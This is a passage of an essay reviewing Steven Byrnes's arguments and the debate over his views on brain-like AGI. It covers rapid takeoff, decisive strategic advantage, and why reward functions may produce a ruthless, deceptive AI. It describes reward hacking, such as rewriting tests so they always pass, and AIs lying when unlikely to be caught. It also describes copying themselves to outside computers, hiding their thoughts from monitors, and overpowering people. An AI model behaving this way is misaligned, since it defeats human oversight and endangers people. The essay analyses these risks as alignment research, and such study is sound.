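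A different commenter argued that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful innovations, perhaps twenty. Researchers might find a few, get a weak AGI, and need years to find the others. Another reader compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all ran, but someone who copies its parts one by one may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This shows that a sudden result is possible, though not that it is likely. The first commenter's main question was why most of the work should come before the first impressive AI rather than after. Byrnes's best answer is that he can't think of any obstacle that would come later, but other people may think of one.

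### What the history of LLMs suggests

In that exchange, Byrnes asked what the improvements in LLM algorithms had been. He gave his own answer in February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Greenblatt's slow step looks realistic if such improvements come in a long series that takes thousands of person-years, but not if developers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find a method.

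Byrnes drew heavily from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The key innovations it tested in small models explained less than a factor of 10, and other innovations in the literature explained less than another factor of 10. Byrnes attributes much of the remainder to the transformer, introduced in 2017, because its advantage over older designs grows with scale. If it were twice as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2018 and twenty times as efficient at the scale of 2025, the usual accounting would record a tenfold improvement even if nobody had changed the algorithm in between.

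Byrnes estimates that the core algorithm has improved about tenfold since 2018, or 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from tuning to the hardware and 8 from better data. Brain-like AI would not depend on a stock of training data, and its small training runs would let researchers test ideas quickly, so he expects researchers to approach the limit even sooner.

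He wrote the post quickly and said he was no expert. The first version put the core improvement at three to five times, and he raised it to ten within days after readers listed techniques he had missed. Small experiments may also understate innovations that help only in large models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a far higher rate for the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of ability. It centrally forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as well as better algorithms in this kind of progress and calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

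One reader of Byrnes's post argued from the same evidence that takeoff will be slower, because if better algorithms contribute so little without more hardware, AIs that automate research will soon run out of improvements. Byrnes doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence either way. It also leaves out the most important step, which is coming up with a new idea like the transformer, and Byrnes predicts another.

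The post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026) challenges the estimate of computing power more directly. People often point out that a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems need billions of miles. The post argues that the teenager also has nearly two decades of other experience and a far bigger network than fits in a car. Known methods can close much of the remaining gap, but usually by computing more for each example. EfficientZero V2, for instance, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan. After two hours of play it beats the human average across a set of Atari games, though in one game with long searches and rare rewards it scores 100 against a human's 70,000. The post concludes that training an AGI will take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best gaming card can provide.

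Byrnes answered that he had estimated the computing from what the brain does, and that learning from few examples was a minor consideration. He also pointed out that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of exploring virtual worlds and watching videos. The writer gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The methods in the post show that learning from less data doesn't necessarily reduce the computing needed. They don't rule out an algorithm that needs less computing, and Byrnes has not published a derivation that would let others compare his guess about the brain with their own.

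### If he is right

Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone outside the lab that built it has put brain-like AI to work, and perhaps before the lab itself has. The early versions would be too weak to sell. Training would be so cheap that developers would not need revenue to pay for it, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the model than by preparing it for customers. When superintelligence arrived, the world would have better chips and LLMs but would otherwise look much as it does now. Christiano's gradual scenario would give much more warning, because the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one.

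Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Governments would gain little by watching giant data centres, and a limit on large training runs would not affect the research he fears most, which is done by people who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. He thinks a ban on toy-model research is too unlikely to be worth discussing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic progress will fail unless governments also limit computing power. If Byrnes is right, limiting computing power would not work either. But if *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is right about training, limits on hardware would still matter.

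For the same reason, Byrnes doubts that campaigns such as Pause AI, which Shapira belongs to, will delay the most dangerous work. Their message is mostly about LLMs, and researchers who want to replace LLMs can agree with it. Many of these researchers already describe their work as making AI more "controllable" or "robust", and Byrnes thinks they are sincere. A long-time Pause AI volunteer replied in the comments that the group objects to increasingly capable AI of every kind. The volunteer admitted that restricting research would be much harder than regulating the biggest companies, but saw regulating them as a first step. Byrnes acknowledges that warnings about AI in general got little attention for decades, until campaigners could point to systems that people had seen for themselves.

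A group with a long lead and a well-kept secret could choose to go slowly and test as it went. Byrnes thinks this might gain months, but not years.

He also sees no good way to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, where one AI could overpower all its rivals. He borrows the term "free energy" for the opportunities that a capable AI could exploit, such as unguarded computers, untapped profits and people it could manipulate. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could gradually use up these opportunities, leaving little for a dangerous one. Byrnes replies that five years of mediocre AGI would use up only the opportunities it could find, leaving the rest for the first superintelligence. He argues that adding a stage of genius-level AI in between would not help, because at least one step would still be large enough for the newcomer to crush everything before it. Even an AI that made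 the world safe and then deleted itself would have held the advantage for a time. One commenter was less troubled by this, because a single AI with that advantage could also secure a good outcome, and a hundred separate chances of disaster could be worse. Byrnes leaves open whether the alternatives would be better.

Byrnes thinks an AI with such an advantage could do without people to run power stations and chip factories almost as soon as AGI exists, partly because he expects the world to already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. A commenter argued that modern industry is fragile and hard to replace, so an AI would depend on people for months or years, and they could use that time to control it. The commenter later granted that under Byrnes's assumptions an AI could rebuild what it needed, though slowly and painfully.

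## Why he expects such AI to be hard to align

If one AI could overpower everyone else, people's survival would depend on that AI's goals. Byrnes expects it to be a "ruthless sociopath" unless someone invents a way to prevent that. Such an AI would lie and cheat whenever that served its goals, and would not care whether people lived or died. But he agrees with most alignment researchers that today's LLMs are generally nice, and he doubts that they are secretly plotting.

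### Where the niceness comes from

Byrnes thinks an LLM's kindness usually deserves the same trust as a person's, because an LLM copies what people write, and people who act kindly in ordinary writing are rarely preparing to betray someone. In *Foom & Doom 2* he sums up the effects of training in three pie charts, one for each stage. Green is nice behaviour that stays nice when circumstances change, red is nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and blue is everything else, such as nonsense and bad temper.

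After pretraining, the green slice is much bigger than the red one, and there is also plenty of blue. RLHF then removes most of the blue. It doesn't change the ratio of green to red, because the two kinds of behaviour look the same to the people rating the answers. Byrnes gives no figures, but suppose pretraining left 57 percent green, 3 percent red and 40 percent blue. Removing all the blue would leave 95 percent green and 5 percent red, so the ratio of green to red would still be 19 to 1.

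RLVR does change the ratio. It rewards a model for completing a task by any means that passes the check, and Byrnes draws the red slice growing as the other two shrink. He bases this partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier LLMs did. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted that some of their early training tasks let models succeed by cheating, and Byrnes expects companies to fix such faults. He sees RLVR as a tradeoff in which developers gain competence but get a larger share of red, and he doesn't know whether they can avoid that increase entirely.

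He suspects that training will always leave models some reason to aim for high scores rather than for what developers want. An AI could probably do any task better by secretly sending out copies of itself to gather resources and power, if it had the chance.

More varied training might not solve the problem. If a model practises 1,000 times on one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward 1,000 times. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can earn reward only 10 times, whereas working out what the grader rewards might help every time. If this simple picture is right, varied training could make models more likely to pursue reward even if every task were free of faults.

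The charts describe only LLMs. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be worse, because it would not imitate human text and so would have no green slice.

### Watching Ahmed

Byrnes argues that observing people would not make an AI care about them. In his example, a man called Ahmed stands in a queue for a few minutes and gets an ice cream, and nobody minds. An observer with no social drives would learn that Ahmed wanted ice cream and that queueing is a way to get it. The observer would have a reason to queue only if they already liked ice cream, and would have no reason to care about Ahmed.

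Most people would react differently, perhaps feeling sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or staying away from the ice cream window if they think only losers go there. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives, which are so familiar that people mistake them for a natural part of intelligence. Understanding other minds is not enough to make someone care about them, since hunters also work out what their prey wants. He cites psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy and only made them better at faking it. He also rejects the idea that an agent with selfish reasons to cooperate in 95 percent of situations will keep cooperating in the other 5 percent.

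The example is a good argument that an AI would not pick up kindness just by watching. Whether it would be ruthless depends on what its programmers reward.

### How rewards go wrong

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes uses AlphaZero to show how much a program's behavior depends on its reward function, which is a tiny part of the program. AlphaZero gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If programmers swapped the two numbers, the same algorithm would become extremely good at losing.

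Specification gaming is easy to find in older AI. A program that learned to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. A system rewarded when its code passes tests can replace them with tests that always pass. Many researchers now consider specification gaming an outdated worry, because an LLM asked to help make paperclips gives sensible help. Byrnes thinks the LLM gets that common sense from imitation, and that only the reward function would shape a brain-like AGI's goals.

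He gives the example of a reward function that penalises lying. It can penalise only the lies it detects, so in practice it penalises getting caught. Similarly, an AI rewarded when people are happy might decide to drug them.

Goals can also go wrong inside the AI. The critic, the part that judges plans, learns to predict reward from experience, so it may misjudge a plan unlike anything the AI has tried. Usually the error corrects itself, because the AI carries out the plan and the critic adjusts to the actual reward. Byrnes thinks LLM researchers overestimate this problem because they picture an AI that stops learning before anyone uses it. But the correction comes too late if the AI has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function, and it never comes if the AI avoids the experience that would supply it. Byrnes's example, which he also used with Shapira,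 is a person who refuses cocaine because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be very rewarding, but the person's critic never learns that because they never try it.

Even an AI with good goals might not keep them. Brain-like AGI would come up with ideas, keep the ones that worked and build on them, so it would change substantially as it ran. An engineer who tested it in January might learn little about how it would behave in June, when it would have options nobody had thought to test. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes describes a dilemma in correcting such an AI. If programmers keep updating its values from a fixed source of judgements, it will eventually reach situations where those judgements no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop updating, the AI's concepts will change and its old values will lose their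 original meaning.

### Using AI to watch AI

Many researchers hope to use weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger, untrusted ones. Byrnes thinks LLMs are trustworthy enough for this but not capable enough to make a huge difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. He also expects supervision to change the weaker AI, because it would have to learn the stronger AI's new ideas to judge them, and those ideas might shift its goals.

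Checking a small sample of decisions would not save much work either. Suppose an AI has spent six months planning a company. A supervisor who looked at one decision in a thousand would not know why the AI had made it, and finding out could mean repeating most of that work. This is a serious problem for judging business strategy, but a supervisor might still recognise an attempt to copy files to an outside computer.

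Ryan Greenblatt, who also objected to Byrnes's views on takeoff, thinks that RLHF, methods for interpreting a network's internal workings, and safeguards against untrustworthy AIs would transfer to a new kind of AI. Another reader suggested that capable, harmless LLMs could do safety research on the dangerous agents. Byrnes answered that capable humans could already do this research, but perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making such agents powerful than into making them safe. His answer gives a reason to doubt that anyone will assign LLMs to the research, but it doesn't address whether they could do it.

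### Kindness as code

Byrnes thinks a learned reward like the one in RLHF would not work for brain-like AGI. It works for LLMs, he argues, only because RLHF gently adjusts behaviour that already exists. Brain-like AGI would start with no useful behaviour, so reinforcement learning would have to build all of it, which takes far stronger optimisation for high scores. Under such optimisation an LLM drifts into harmless nonsense, but a powerful planner could find plans that exploit errors in the learned reward and work in the real world.

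Byrnes wants a reward function that people can read as code. Readable code can have loopholes too, and he thinks the reward function would have to depend partly on the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. His model is the human brain, whose reward function sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms. He guesses that the genome specifies these with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. A writer in Asterisk agrees that alignment researchers should study how the brain's steering system teaches the rest of the brain.

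He has proposed two main ingredients, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, and it develops into pride in being a certain kind of person. Byrnes would leave out the human pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights.

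Neither Sympathy Reward nor Approval Reward is safe alone. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward could counter this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes, but an AI that craved admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. The AI could also be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or sympathise with the wrong things and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes wavered on whether an AI would stay honest once it had no chance of getting caught, and concluded that it could, but only under certain conditions.

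He explains one of those conditions with the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might do so because people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and comes to admire others who do. Byrnes prefers the second route. An AI that depended on particular people's approval could get it by only seeming honest. An AI that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes explains his own concern for honesty the same way.

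This leads him to his favourite plan, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people their options. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem worse. Even if the AI were honest and right, people might not believe it.

In *Reward Function Design*, a companion to his December 2025 post, Byrnes says human social instincts seem to prove that a suitable reward function can exist. He has since said only that a solution "probably exists", because kindness might also require growing up in a human body, among people, at human speed. His account of the brain's social drives still needs experimental support. He told Shapira in 2025 that he had no viable plan, and in July 2026 he still had "no great plan for controlling AGI motivations at all".

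### Friendly agents as counterevidence

By the time of his second interview with Byrnes, Shapira had become slightly less pessimistic. He had once expected that even an AI making coffee would try to take control of everything around it. Now he was using coding agents that did long tasks, then stopped and waited for the next instruction. Byrnes replied that he expected future, more powerful AIs to be a different kind, with a different disposition.

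He had set out the argument in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imagined conversation with an optimist. An AI that founds a successful company cannot be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes knows of only two ways it could find good ones. It may imitate people, which gives it their decency but keeps it from going far beyond what they know. Or it may be a consequentialist, which searches for whatever actions will achieve its goals. He thinks only a consequentialist could become superintelligent, whether developers start from an LLM or from something new. On this view, a friendly coding agent is not evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because the agent gets its abilities mainly from imitation.

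One reader thought it more than 50 percent likely that developers could keep an LLM-based AGI nice by giving it a good character early on and continuing that training as it learned. Byrnes answered, as he also told Shapira, that open-ended learning would eventually overwhelm the original niceness. The reader replied that developers could reserve a share of all later training for character. That is a good answer to the claim that niceness must fade, but the character training would still need a reward that an AI could not earn by pretending to be nice.

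Another reader argued that humans evolved under pressure to seem like good allies, and most of them became decent. The reader said that pretending to care about friends is hard work and people see through it, and that developers would have even better ways to catch an AI, since they could inspect its thoughts and rerun situations. Byrnes doubts that pretending is hard for a sociopath, and notes that anyone can switch between discussing a television character and discussing the actor. He argues that a ruthless AI could copy any behaviour that worked for a sincere one, and that if developers caught it scheming and trained it to stop, it might learn to hide its thoughts. He also points out that evolution selected the human reward function over many generations, whereas programmers usually just write one.

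When asked what would change his mind, Byrnes listed results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used RLVR alone and got an AI that was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if an AI was not psychopathic after so much RLVR that its chain of thought was no longer in any recognisable language. He might be confused if RLVR produced answers that the pretrained model had almost no chance of finding, even with the cleverest sampling. Today's friendly agents do not meet the first condition, because their developers all start from pretraining.

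### Less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

Byrnes still considers alignment more tractable than Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which gave humans drives that can lead to behaviour that works against reproduction, such as using contraception. Evolution had to find the drives that shape what each person wants, but Byrnes thinks AI programmers can skip that step by writing the drives themselves. However, he thinks nobody yet knows what to write.

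Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about more than future results. For example, a person who wants to be a good friend cares about how they act, and can apply all their intelligence to being one. He said Yudkowsky believes a superintelligence would, by default, care only about outcomes.

A commenter objected that this view appeared in none of the writings Byrnes cited. The commenter thought the difficulty was that an AI unwilling to commit murder itself might build a successor that would, much as someone disgusted by insects might build a robot to pick them up. An AI that wanted more people to be alive, however, would have a reason to give its successor the same goal. Byrnes answered that some goals could be passed on to successors without being only about the distant future. An AI that wanted him to have power eventually might lock him up and take over on his behalf, while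 one that wanted him to keep power throughout would have to let him stay in charge. The commenter agreed that such a goal could last but still called it consequentialist, and doubted that Yudkowsky would disagree. Byrnes added a note to his post saying that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

Third, they differ on how precisely developers must specify an AI's goals. Yudkowsky thinks only a very narrow range of goals would work. Byrnes thinks an AI might not need a perfect idea of a good future if it wanted to hand power to people or to a long process of reflection. He also doubts that there is a single well-defined scale for judging how good a future is.

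Byrnes told Shapira in 2026 that if he had to pick a number for P(doom), he would pick 90 percent, with "all sorts of caveats" about what it means. He compared the situation to a film in which the hero seems trapped, except that the real world has no screenwriters to come up with an escape. He finds it hard to imagine things going well, though he said that this is partly a fact about him. Even a working reward function would not be enough, because the developers of the first brain-like AGI would have to use it, and someone would still have to stop other groups from building a dangerous one.
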